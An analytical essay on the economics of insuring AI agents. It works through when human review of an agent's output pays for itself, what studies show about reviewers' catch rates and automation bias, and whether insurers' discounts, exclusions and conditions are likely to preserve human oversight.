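To do for price quotes what Swiss Re did for cars, the oven seller's insurer would first need something to count. Miles vary in danger, but they are a reasonable measure of how much a car has been driven. Quotes for a $20 door seal and a $190,000 kitchen would each count as one, even though the kitchen quote can cost the firm thousands of times as much.

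The insurer would also need to know when something went wrong. People notice most crashes immediately, and a self-driving company has to report the serious ones to the federal government. An AI agent could have a clean record because its mistakes are hard to see. If it gives a customer a quote that is far too high, the customer may buy from someone else. If it gives bad wiring advice, the result might be a fire two years later, when nobody remembers that an AI wrote the advice.

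Swiss Re had 600,000 claims against ordinary motorists to use as a human benchmark. Nobody has comparable figures for how often sales clerks get prices wrong, because firms usually fix such mistakes without telling an insurer. So an insurer can't tell whether an AI agent that gets five quotes in 1,000 wrong is more or less accurate than the clerk it replaced.

Waymo's studies compare self-driving cars with human drivers. Even good figures comparing AI agents with clerks would not show a firm whether to keep human review, because that decision requires comparing the agent alone with the agent and a reviewer together. An agent might make fewer mistakes than a clerk and still make enough to justify a review, depending on what the review costs and how much it catches.

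Some office and medical work is easier to measure. Utah's prescription pilot programs count every renewal and compare the AI's decision with a doctor's. But harm from a bad renewal may not appear for months, and the hospital that treats the patient may not know that an AI was involved.

The oven seller could produce some of the missing evidence itself, without waiting for claims. For 60 working days, it could have a clerk read a random half of the agent's quotes before they go out, then have someone else check all the quotes that were sent. If the agent writes 1,000 quotes a day and gets five wrong, it would make about 150 mistakes in each half over that period. If the clerk caught 60 per cent, about 60 wrong quotes would reach customers from the reviewed half and 150 from the other, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

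## When does human review save an insurer more than it costs?

The oven seller's experiment would measure how many of the agent's mistakes a clerk catches. The firm and its insurer would also need to know how often the agent is wrong, what a mistake costs, what a check costs, and how often the clerk changes something that was already right. Review saves money when the losses it prevents, minus the losses it causes, exceed the cost of checking.

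### The break-even error rate

Suppose the agent drafts wiring advice, and an electrician checks each item before it goes out. The figures in this example are invented. Each check costs $15, and a wrong item costs $20,000 on average. The electrician catches 60 per cent of the agent's errors, but in 0.1 per cent of all items she replaces good advice with bad, which also costs $20,000.

If the agent gets 0.5 per cent of items wrong, the saving per item before the cost of review is:

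(0.005 × 0.60 × $20,000) − (0.001 × $20,000) = $60 − $20 = $40

After paying the electrician, the gain is $25 per item. The table repeats the sum for other error rates, with the same electrician.

| Agent's error rate | Loss without review | Loss prevented | Loss added | Effect on losses | Effect after the $15 check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $200 | $120 | $20 | $100 saved | $85 saved |
| 0.5% | $100 | $60 | $20 | $40 saved | $25 saved |
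| 0.2% | $40 | $24 | $20 | $4 saved | $11 lost |
| 0.1% | $20 | $12 | $20 | $8 added | $23 lost |

At 0.1 per cent, the electrician makes the advice worse on average, so review would add to claims even if she worked for nothing. The break-even error rate is the one at which the losses she prevents equal the losses she adds plus her pay:

($20 + $15) ÷ (0.60 × $20,000) = 0.29 per cent

The answer depends heavily on what each kind of mistake costs. If a wrong override only delayed good advice and cost $2,000, the break-even rate would fall to 0.14 per cent. If the average mistake of either kind cost $200, as it might for price quotes, a $15 check at a 0.5 per cent error rate would save only 40 cents.

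### Who keeps the saving

An insurer that pays the claims but not the electrician breaks even at a lower rate, 0.17 per cent. Between 0.17 and 0.29 per cent, review reduces claims by less than it costs the seller. At 0.2 per cent, for example, an insurer that required review without cutting the premium would save $4 per item, while the seller would spend $15.

At 0.5 per cent, both the seller and the insurer can gain from review. If the insurer pays every loss in full, the seller needs a premium cut of at least $15 per item to justify review, and the insurer can afford a cut of up to $40. A $30 cut would leave the seller $15 better off and the insurer $10. Competition should push the cut towards $40, but only if rival insurers can also tell that the electrician is good at her job. No insurer publishes a discount of this kind, so the seller might have to wait for a better claims record to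 lower its premium.

A deductible can partly replace a discount as an incentive for human review. If the seller pays the first $10,000 of each $20,000 loss, review saves the seller $20 per item in deductible payments, which is more than the $15 the check costs.

### How many mistakes do reviewers catch?

The assumed catch rate of 60 per cent may be too high when the mistakes look plausible. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people who knew Python a coding agent and six programming tasks each. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but had a hidden defect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they resolved the defect in only 28 of 71 attempts, or 39 per cent. If the electrician also caught only 39 per cent of mistakes, the break-even error rate would rise to 0.44 per cent.

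Programmers who rated themselves advanced caught 57 per cent of the defects and self-rated beginners caught 17 per cent, although those groups had only seven and six people respectively. Catch rates varied even more by defect, from 8 to 75 per cent.

The participants were poor judges of their own checking. In 34 of the 43 misses with a confidence rating, they rated the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. An insurer could therefore learn little from such a reviewer's signature. Review times would be more useful, because participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went on fixing the code.

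Mistakes were also far more common in this experiment than an insurer would hope to find in an office. The agent's first attempt was wrong in two-thirds of the tasks, including two with obvious failures as well as those with hidden defects. An obvious failure seemed to put people on guard, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after one, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, but if attention really fades that fast, an electrician who sees 199 good items for every bad one could catch far fewer than 39 per cent of the bad ones.

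Better displays may not solve the problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record that users see of a web-browsing agent's work and tested it on 12 people. With the new version, participants found errors faster but judged the agent's answers no more accurately overall. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

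Part of the difficulty is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of very experienced radiologists from 82 to 46 per cent, and of the least experienced from 80 to 20. Many of the radiologists would probably have rated those mammograms correctly without the suggestions.

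The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. If the electrician can approve an item with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it, the insurer should expect her to catch fewer mistakes.

### When a person makes the AI worse

People can also spoil good AI work. The best-known evidence is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than whichever was better alone. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In 1,000 such cases, the AI alone would make 270 mistakes and the team 310. The people would therefore introduce 40 more mistakes than they corrected,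 and their time would be an added cost.

More recent medical studies have had mostly similar results. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) reanalysed data from six clinical settings. In all six, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone but worse than the AI alone. *RareLens* (2026) reports the same pattern for rare diseases. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI help improved doctors' diagnoses, but which did not show that doctors with AI did better than the AI alone.

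People working with AI seem to do worse than they could partly because they ignore its good advice. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, had 101 American doctors write treatment plans, some with help from GPT-5.4. The help improved their plans, but they often left out valuable recommendations from the AI and scored below many AI systems working alone. If they had included those recommendations, the combined plans would have beaten both the doctors and the AI. The doctors evidently knew things the AI did not, so an insurer could have gained from combining the two.

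The gain from human review can be small even when people and the AI make different mistakes. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared more than 420 people with GPT-5-mini, a small model, on a wide range of questions. The AI was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9 per cent of the questions. Sending questions to people when the AI seemed unsure raised accuracy only from 68.9 to 69.3 per cent, because the AI was often confident when it was wrong. The participants were recruited online, and a qualified electrician should know more about wiring than they did about their questions.

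Most of these studies measured people who used AI to reach an answer rather than people who approved or rejected finished work. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) comes closer to the reviewer's job, using hospital records to follow nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists at first rejected 30 per cent of the clots that the AI flagged, but only 12 per cent by the second year. They may have learned when to trust the AI or checked the scans less carefully.

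The same data include rare evidence of wrong overrides. When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had not found, both the radiologist and the AI found no clot in 54 per cent of the follow-up scans done within 30 days. Some of the original clots may have been real and dissolved with treatment, so the figure is an upper limit on the share of mistaken diagnoses among the cases with these follow-up scans.

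Review has also worked in some cases. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) asked 66 law students to check debt-collection cases against seven legal requirements. Some of the students had an AI assistant that recommended an answer and cited the exact passage behind it. These students caught most of the assistant's mistakes and scored higher than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements. Averaged across all seven, they were right about 93.7 per cent of the time, compared with 92.7 per cent for the assistant. Review therefore removed about one error in seven, after allowing for the errors it added, but the difference could be due to chance.

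In Khosravi and Huo's data, teams of a person and an AI also did better than either alone on a coding benchmark designed for collaboration. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that people and AI together answered 81.7 per cent of quiz questions correctly, more than the best AI on the team. But the people mostly chose between answers from two AI systems, and only 7.7 per cent of final answers differed from both. A second model might have provided much of that benefit without a person.

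The law students' task suggests that an insurer should expect review to work best when checking an answer is much quicker than producing it. The students could compare the AI's answer with a highlighted passage instead of finding the answer themselves. A lawyer can check a citation in the same way, and an electrician can compare a circuit's rating with the maker's data sheet. But if the electrician has to redesign the circuit to discover that the agent's plan is bad, checking the plan is no quicker than doing the work herself.

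### Checking only the risky steps

A reviewer who checks every job spends most of the day on work that was fine. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* proposes applying the break-even test to each job separately. The insurer or customer should intervene when the expected reduction in the claim at least equals the extra cost of intervening. The intervention could be human review or a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system where mistakes do no damage.

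To estimate the claim, the researchers score every action in the agent's log by how hard it is to undo, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, when it happens, and how clearly the log would show that the agent caused a loss. They multiply the other factors by the difficulty of undoing the action, which is zero for reading a file, 0.8 for sending an email and 1 for permanently deleting something. An agent that only reads files therefore cannot cause a claim under this method. The researchers then combine the score with the value of the customer's assets and the terms of the policy.

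In one of the study's examples, an AI agent takes ten steps to fix a date-reading error and then change a live database. The estimated chance of failure is about 6 per cent after eight steps and rises to 23 per cent with the ninth, which changes the database. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is about $6,450. At the study's assumed price of $80, an engineer's review just before the ninth step would pay for itself if it removed a little over 1 per cent of that loss. Most of the earlier steps only read files, so reviewing those steps would achieve almost nothing.

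The researchers first tested the method on 25,000 simulated jobs for four kinds of customer, from firms whose agents mostly look things up to firms whose agents handle money. A single price for everyone was wrong by $17,700 per job on average, compared with $569 for a price based on the customer, the task and the log. The $569 figure overstates the method's accuracy because the simulation generated the agents' actions from the same failure probabilities that the method had to predict.

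Accurate prices did not reduce the largest losses, because a premium only moves a loss from the customer to the insurer. The test of prevention used 1,000 real logs from SWE-smith, a collection of coding agents' attempts at software tasks. It measured tail loss, here the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of jobs.

| When to intervene | Share of jobs | Tail loss |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | About $11,000 |
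| Whenever the agent uses a dangerous kind of tool | 25.7% | $5,018 |
| Whenever a panel of AI models recommends it | 51.3% | About $3,100 |
| When the expected saving exceeds the cost | 18.8% | $3,069 |

The targeted rule cut tail loss by 72 per cent while leaving more than four-fifths of jobs unreviewed. If a similar rule worked for wiring advice, the electrician could spend an hour on each dangerous plan instead of 15 minutes on every plan.

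The test involved no human reviewers and no paid insurance claims. The agents' actions were real, but the researchers assigned the dollar losses using fixed rules drawn from public incidents and scenarios. They also assumed that each intervention removes a set share of the expected loss. Their general formula allows for reviewers who make things worse, but their calculations leave out that possibility. The 72 per cent therefore measures how well the rule finds the jobs with large assumed losses. The experiments on reviewers give good reason to expect less from human reviewers in practice.

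An expert who checked 300 logs accepted the labels on 295 unchanged, but fully endorsed the reasoning behind the loss in only 54 per cent of cases and partly endorsed it in the rest. The expert also could not confirm the dollar amounts without real claims. The risk score is a fairly weak predictor. Given one failed coding job and one successful one, it ranks the failed job as riskier about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Only 41 of the 1,000 real logs were in the financial category, where mistakes cost the most.

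### Charging for what the agent may do

Zhu proposes pricing by autonomy and permissions, which would build some of the same reasoning into the premium before the agent starts work. Suppose two oven sellers each have $10 million in revenue. One lets its agent draft emails for staff to send, and the other lets its agent pay suppliers. If premiums were based on revenue, both sellers would pay the same amount. Under Zhu's proposal, the seller whose agent can move money would pay more.

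The proposal sorts AI systems into five levels. Assistants only produce text or code. Copilots can prepare actions, but a person makes the important decisions. Autonomous agents carry out actions themselves, multi-agent systems divide work among several agents, and cyber-physical systems control equipment such as robots. Within a level, the price would depend on what the system can do, such as move money, contact outsiders, change live software or decide who gets a loan. The insurer would then adjust the price for controls, including approval steps, activity logs and ways to reverse a mistake.

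Zhu also drafts a sample condition that requires the policyholder to maintain "documented human confirmation or equivalent approved control" for important transactions, outside messages, software releases and similar actions. A second clause requires the policyholder to tell the insurer if it removes an approval step, which would help reduce moral hazard. Zhu advises against refusing claims over trivial lapses.

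The proposal gives no surcharges or discounts, so we can't tell from it how much an approval step is worth. An agent's permissions are a good guide to how much damage it could do, but its autonomy is a poorer guide to how often it will go wrong, as Waymo's claims record suggests. If the wiring agent's error rate were 0.1 per cent, removing the electrician would reduce losses, yet an insurer that always charged more for autonomy would raise the premium. The words "equivalent approved control" would allow the insurer to avoid this if it accepts good test results or automatic limits in place of a person.

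### One fault, a thousand claims

Even if review doesn't reduce the average loss, an insurer may want it because it reduces accumulation risk. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* gives a formula for a portfolio in which one shared fault can affect every customer. As the number of customers grows, the variance of the average claim approaches:

q × (1 − q) × (F − N)²

Here q is the chance of the fault in a given year, F is the average claim cost per customer in a year with the fault, and N is the average in a normal year. Variance measures how widely results spread, and its square root, the standard deviation, expresses that spread in dollars. Selling enough policies evens out customers' individual good and bad luck, but it can't remove the gap between a normal year and a fault year, because every customer is in the same kind of year. Narrowing that gap reduces the spread that remains.

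Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms whose agents run on the same model, and each year there is a 1 per cent chance of a fault that affects all of them. Without review, claims cost $2,000 per firm in a normal year and $102,000 in a fault year. With review, claims rise to $2,600 per firm in a normal year because reviewers sometimes override correct decisions, but fall to $42,600 in a fault year because reviewers catch 60 per cent of the errors from the fault.

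| | Normal year | Fault year | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $2,000 | $102,000 | $3,000 | $9,950 |
| Reviewers catch 60% of the fault's errors | $2,600 | $42,600 | $3,000 | $3,980 |
| Reviewers catch 8% of the fault's errors | $2,600 | $94,600 | $3,520 | $9,150 |

With good reviewers, the average loss is the same, but the insurer's bill in the bad year falls from $102 million to $42.6 million. If the insurer holds enough capital to pay for such a year, and capital costs 5 per cent a year, review saves it about $2,970 per firm annually. That would pay for 198 checks at $15 each, enough to cover all the advice from a firm that gives wiring advice four times a week, but not all the quotes from a firm that sends 1,000 a day.

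The last row uses the catch rate for the hardest defect in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, a defect nearly everyone missed. People share blind spots, as copies of a model do, and if the fault falls into one, review increases the average loss and barely narrows the gap.

A reviewer is more likely to catch a shared fault if she has information the AI lacks. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), a theoretical paper, shows that the value of combining a person with an AI depends partly on how much their evidence overlaps. A more capable AI can make the team less accurate if the person combines its judgment with her own evidence badly. The electrician's approval adds nothing if she and the agent both rely on the same misprinted data sheet, but she can catch the mistake if she measures the circuit herself.

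Insurers could also get much of the benefit without full review. If each of the 1,000 firms made 198 checks a year, together they would make nearly 800 every working day. If a fault caused errors in 5 per cent of the agents' work, reviewers would see about 40 wrong items on the first day. Even if they caught only 8 per cent of these, they would find about three. The insurer could then warn every customer, which could prevent most of the following month's losses, though not the first day's, provided that firms reported such errors promptly and could switch their agents off.

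How much review is worth to an insurer depends partly on the price of capital. In the portfolio simulated in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, the best available controls raised the share of jobs worth insuring from 51.5 to 67.5 per cent when the insurer had to charge heavily for extreme losses. When it charged nothing for them, the cost of the controls reduced the share from 100 to 91.6 per cent. The study also recommends policy limits, reinsurance (insurance for insurers), exclusions or government support for shared faults. For firms whose agents produce thousands of outputs a day, a policy limit will often be cheaper than reviewing every output.

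### Who pays for what the reviewer misses

Review can also change which insurer pays. Suppose the agent's supplier would pay half the cost of errors in wiring advice that nobody checked. At a 0.5 per cent error rate, the total expected loss is $100 per item, so the oven seller's insurer and the supplier's insurer each expect to pay $50. If the electrician approves every item, the total falls to $60, but the supplier argues that she made the final decision, and the oven seller's insurer pays all of it. Review has reduced expected losses by $40 per item, but the oven seller's insurer pays $10 more while the supplier's insurer pays $50 less.

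At these figures, the seller's insurer gains from review only if the supplier would otherwise have paid less than 40 per cent of the losses. This is probably usual, because most AI suppliers' contracts already limit what they owe. But the two insurers' interests still differ, because the supplier's insurer benefits from a contract that makes the customer check everything, even if the customer's staff catch very little.

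Testudo told Insurance Insider US that law firms that review AI output already take on the supplier's liability. The same may be happening in medicine. Wu and colleagues observe that AI developers expect doctors to review every output and take responsibility for it, but that a highly accurate system can make doctors more likely to accept its occasional errors. A doctor's malpractice insurer could therefore take on more liability while the doctor becomes less likely to notice a mistake.

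*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* notes that organisations often keep human sign-off so that somebody is accountable when an agent makes an expensive mistake. It argues that they should use people where review reduces losses, rather than as "a default liability shield". Accountability has some value to an insurer, because a reviewer who must answer for a mistake may check more carefully. Her catch rate already includes that benefit, so the insurer should not count it again.

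An insurer should therefore read both the customer's review procedure and its contract with its AI supplier before giving a discount for sign-off. The oven seller could ask the supplier to remain liable for faults in the model even after the electrician approves the advice. If the supplier agreed, the electrician's checks could reduce the total loss without moving the remaining loss onto the seller's policy.

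## Can insurance slow the removal of human oversight?

A firm that pays an electrician $15 to check each piece of wiring advice can save that money by letting its AI agent work alone. An insurer could give the firm a reason to keep her by charging less for checked work or refusing to cover unchecked work. There is no public evidence that any firm has kept or hired a reviewer because of its insurance, and insurers' record with cyber insurance gives reason to doubt that they will slow the removal of human reviewers.

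### Insurers as private regulators

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the best-known case for regulation by insurers in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). They argue that insurance can make people more careful, although economists usually expect the opposite. They reason that an insurer that has already collected the premium gains from every accident its customer avoids. If it finds a cheap precaution, it can require it, cut the premium by more than the precaution costs, and win customers from its rivals.

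The Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, a shorter version of the article, describes how insurers already do this. They send engineers to inspect landfills, review product designs, and help write fire codes. Many car insurers have given a 20 per cent discount for a transmitter that helps recover stolen cars. A discount lets each customer decide whether a precaution is worth the trouble. If an insurer offered a discount for having an electrician check an agent's wiring advice, a seller with an unreliable agent would probably keep the electrician, while a seller with a very reliable agent might let the electrician go and pay the full premium.

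Ben-Shahar and Logue also defend checking applications only after a claim, because it enforces honesty cheaply. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, 20 of them claim in a year, and finding out whether a firm reviewed its agent's work costs $5,000. Investigating only those 20 costs $100,000 instead of $5 million, and the other 980 still have a reason to tell the truth.

Some of the best evidence for the theory comes from workers' compensation, the American insurance for injuries at work. Insurers adjust each employer's premium to reflect its past claims, and there is some direct evidence that this has made workplaces safer, especially large ones. The method would work less well for a small firm with an AI agent. If the firm had a 2 per cent chance of a claim each year, it would average one claim every fifty years, so an insurer could not tell from the firm's claims record whether the firm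 had dismissed its human reviewer.

Trout and colleagues apply the theory to AI agents. They want insurers to base prices on a system's safeguards and test results, and to keep monitoring the system after the sale. They cite the precedent of Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to manage the new hazards of electricity. The authors include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, AIUC, the broker Aon, and the insurers QBE and Generali, though according to the paper, not every author endorses every claim. Many of their employers would profit if more businesses bought or insured AI agents.

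*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, argues that insurers should require good AI governance as a condition of full cover instead of excluding AI. It lists practices such as documentation, bias detection, hostile testing, monitoring and planning for incidents. The list does not include human approval of the AI's output, so an insurer could follow all of the essay's advice and still let a firm remove its reviewers.

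### What cyber insurers did and did not achieve

The OECD essay uses cyber insurance as its model, arguing that insurers lower premiums for good safeguards and that their requirements have improved security at many companies. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also says that nervous cyber insurers helped make multi-factor authentication standard.

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, give a much less favourable account. They write that insurers set most cyber premiums by a company's revenue or industry, so companies that invested in security often paid no less. Insurers relied on long questionnaires that missed important details, such as how a company had set up its multi-factor authentication. A proper inspection would have revealed more, but customers and brokers disliked intrusive assessments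 and could go to a competitor.

Cyber insurers also had poor evidence about which safeguards worked. After an attack, the lawyers whom insurers supplied to oversee the investigation sometimes didn't want anyone to record what protection the company had, because a plaintiff might use the information in court. Insurers didn't expect the wave of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurers in this position tend to limit their customers' liability without reducing the risk.

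*Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) started with every cyber insurance filing in California and discarded the policies whose price did not vary with revenue, industry or security controls, which left 26 pricing formulas. Under the formula in one filing that offered discounts for firewalls, an information company with $40 million in revenue would pay $3,630 a year, with discounts of up to 25 per cent.

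At least one insurer did offer discounts for security, but the largest was worth only about $900. At $15 a check, that would pay for 60 checks of wiring advice a year. The example comes from a filing, so it shows what the insurer planned to charge, not how many customers received the discount.

Customers can also claim a discount for a control they don't have. Suppose a firm has a 2 per cent chance of a $150,000 claim and can get a $900 discount by giving a false answer. Lying would put $3,000 of expected insurance payments at risk if the insurer investigated every claim, so it stops being worthwhile once the insurer investigates about 30 per cent of them. That rate of investigation is probably enough to keep the firm honest about a firewall. But if the lie also saves the firm a reviewer's salary of $45,000, even investigating every claim is a weak deterrent.

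A discount couldn't cover that salary either, because the oven seller's entire premium in the earlier pricing example was $5,000. An insurer can therefore use price to encourage cheap precautions, such as checking the few riskiest jobs, but not to fund a full-time reviewer at a small firm. It has more influence when it refuses cover, because a firm may need insurance to keep its customers.

Other insurance scholars accept that insurers take steps against moral hazard, but think it is a mistake to expect them to replace safety regulation. An insurer can make a steady profit from careless customers if it charges them enough. It may also gain little from finding out which precautions work, since its competitors can copy what it learns.

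Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI agents to be even harder for insurers than cyber risk, for reasons similar to those that make office mistakes harder to count than car crashes. Trout, who works for AIUC, replied in a post for the Institute for Law & AI. He too raised the possibility that outside checks of AI systems could become a box-ticking exercise.

Early signs suggest that some insurers are asking for more. CSIS reports that Beazley's underwriters now ask structured questions about AI governance as a condition of cover. But these questions still amount to a questionnaire, the method Schwarcz and Wolff blame for much of what went wrong with cyber insurance.

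### How an exclusion changes the incentive to check

An insurer that excludes AI losses gives up the power to set conditions on them, but the exclusion may make a firm more careful. In the earlier wiring example, the agent's mistakes cost an average of $100 per item without review and $60 with the electrician's $15 check. The table shows what the seller gains per item under three kinds of policy, assuming it has already paid the premium and there is no deductible. It also shows the effect of a check in which a clerk clicks "approve" at no cost and catches nothing.

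| Policy | Gain from the electrician's check | Gain from a worthless click |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors covered, checked or not | $15 lost | Nothing |
| AI errors excluded, checked or not | $25 gained | Nothing |
| AI errors excluded unless a person approved the item | $85 gained | $100 gained |

If the policy covers losses in full, the seller pays for the check and the insurer gets all the benefit. If the policy excludes losses entirely, the seller bears them, so it has a reason to pay for a check only if it works. If approval restores cover, the seller has a strong reason to obtain approval, but it does better by using the free click than by paying the electrician.

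By this reasoning, the flat exclusions in the ISO forms should encourage useful oversight, even though they don't mention oversight. But they can do so only if the seller knows about them. Many firms renew a policy each year without reading every endorsement, and a firm that wrongly believes it is covered will act as if it were. CSIS argues that the gap between the cover businesses think they have and the cover they have is widening, though it cites no survey of policyholders that measures this.

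The seller also has to be able to pay for the harm. Suppose it is worth $500,000, and its wiring advice has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $5 million fire. Paying an electrician $10,000 a year to check the advice could cut that chance to 0.4 per cent. Her checks would prevent $30,000 of expected harm a year, but they would save the seller only $3,000 because it can't lose more than it owns, so it has no financial reason to hire her. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that AI developers likewise have no financial reason to prevent harm beyond the amount that would bankrupt them.

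In that case, excluding AI would make oversight less likely. An insurer covering the full $5 million would save $30,000 from the electrician's checks, so it could fund them by lowering the premium. If the insurer excludes AI, nobody else has enough money at stake to justify paying for the checks.

The effect of exclusions may also be temporary. According to CSIS, the insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about whether AI can be insured would prove "exaggerated or unwarranted". They noted that existing policies were already paying some AI claims, and they expected a separate market for AI cover to develop, as one did for cyber. If they are right, firms that lose cover will be able to buy it in that market, and its terms will matter more than the exclusions in their existing policies.

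### Have firms changed what they do?

Withdrawing insurance can stop a whole industry. CSIS gives an example from 2012, when the United States and its European allies used sanctions to deny liability insurance to tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports require that insurance, so the tankers could not unload and shipowners stopped taking the cargo.

AI has no equivalent of the port. Business customers often ask suppliers for proof of insurance, but a customer that asks only for proof of a $1 million general liability policy may never learn that the policy excludes AI. The oven seller could lose its AI cover and keep using its agent as before.

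CSIS predicts that exclusions will slow the adoption of AI, and InsuranceNewsNet's *Insurers Scale Back AI Coverage Amid Fears of Billion-Dollar Claims* expects smaller businesses in particular to pull back from using it. Neither names a firm that has cancelled an AI project, or added or kept a human reviewer, because it lost insurance coverage.

Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60 per cent of business leaders admitted to deliberately slowing their use of AI, but the leaders said their reason was concern about errors and malfunctions, not insurance. The Geneva Association found that more than 90 per cent of corporate insurance buyers in six countries wanted cover designed for AI threats, and more than two-thirds would pay at least 10 per cent more for it. Those answers suggest that firms care about insurance, but they do not show whether firms would change how they supervise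 AI to get it.

Evidence is missing partly because the ISO exclusions are less than a year old. Researchers could look for an effect by comparing similar firms with and without an exclusion, before and after renewal. But they would need to know which policies include the exclusions, and insurers don't publish that.

### Ways round the insurer

A firm that dislikes its insurer's conditions can look for another. If its insurer requires an electrician to check all its wiring advice and a rival doesn't, the firm may save more by switching than it would lose by giving up any discount from the first insurer. The rival would then attract careless firms and might eventually have to raise its prices, but that could take years when claims are rare.

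Large companies can insure themselves. Insurance Journal reported in October 2025, citing the Financial Times, that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one person said the true figure was much lower. Everyone the newspaper spoke to agreed that the cover fell far short of the possible losses from lawsuits. OpenAI was therefore considering using some of the roughly $60 billion it had from investors to insure itself, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*.

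CSIS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have also explored setting up a captive, an insurance company that a business owns to insure itself. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some cyber and platform risks since the 2010s. A captive has little independence to demand more human oversight from its owner, but it often passes some of the risk to outside reinsurers, which can set their own conditions.

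When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). It also disclosed that insurance had not fully paid for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

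Anthropic can afford such a settlement. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts its funds on hand at $131 billion, and $1.5 billion is a little over 1 per cent of that. A company that pays its own losses has a good reason to prevent them, up to the point where they would ruin it, but it has no outside underwriter who can insist on a precaution its managers would prefer to skip.

AI suppliers also take on some of their customers' risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google all promise to protect customers against certain intellectual property claims, according to CSIS. For most other losses, OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to the customer's last twelve months of fees, and other suppliers have similar terms.

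That division could change which checks a firm keeps. Suppose the oven seller's AI writes a manual that copies a rival's drawings and gives the wrong gap to leave behind the oven. If the supplier's promise covers the copying, the seller loses little by not checking for it. But if the wrong gap causes a fire, the supplier might owe at most $24,000 in fees, so the seller still has a strong reason to have an engineer check the measurements.

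Small firms can simply go without cover. Unlike Anthropic, the oven seller could not pay a large claim, but it might never face one. Insurers therefore have the least influence over the firms with the least money to lose, whose victims most need the insurance.

### When insurers prefer monitored autonomy

Insurers might end up encouraging firms to replace human approval with software. An underwriter can test an automated spending limit, but can't easily test whether a clerk will still be paying attention months later. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers work with the companies that supply AI models to track how policyholders use them and to monitor their controls. Insurers would then get regular data from an agent's operation, compared with one answer a year from a questionnaire about human review.

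Good automatic checks can also make a reviewer cost more than they save. In the wiring example, the electrician is worth her pay only if the agent gets more than 0.29 per cent of items wrong. Suppose software blocks half of the agent's mistakes, cutting the error rate from 0.5 to 0.25 per cent. If she still catches 60 per cent of the remaining mistakes, her checks reduce losses by only $10 per item but cost $15.

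The insurer would still gain from her checks, but too little to pay for them through a discount. Her checks would be worth more if the software blocked cheap mistakes but missed expensive ones, or if she measured the circuit herself and found errors the software can't detect. An insurer that looks only at the overall error rate could wrongly conclude that she is no longer needed.

Insurers may also have a commercial interest in autonomous AI. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) predicts that traditional markets such as car insurance will decline and that cover for AI agents will offer new growth. An insurer that hopes to sell policies for autonomous agents is unlikely to demand so much human approval that customers stop wanting the agents.

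New laws could have the same effect. Connecticut passed a law in 2026 to license up to five independent organisations to verify AI systems in a voluntary pilot starting in July 2027. The state will set the safety outcomes, and the organisations will write the technical criteria. A company will be able to use its system's verification as evidence in a lawsuit. A bill in Ohio would go further and presume that the company is not liable for the kinds of harm the verification covers. If the criteria accept automatic controls in place of a person, a firm could get this protection, and perhaps cheaper insurance, for an agent that nobody supervises closely. CSIS supports such schemes, and it discloses that its research was sponsored by Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea.

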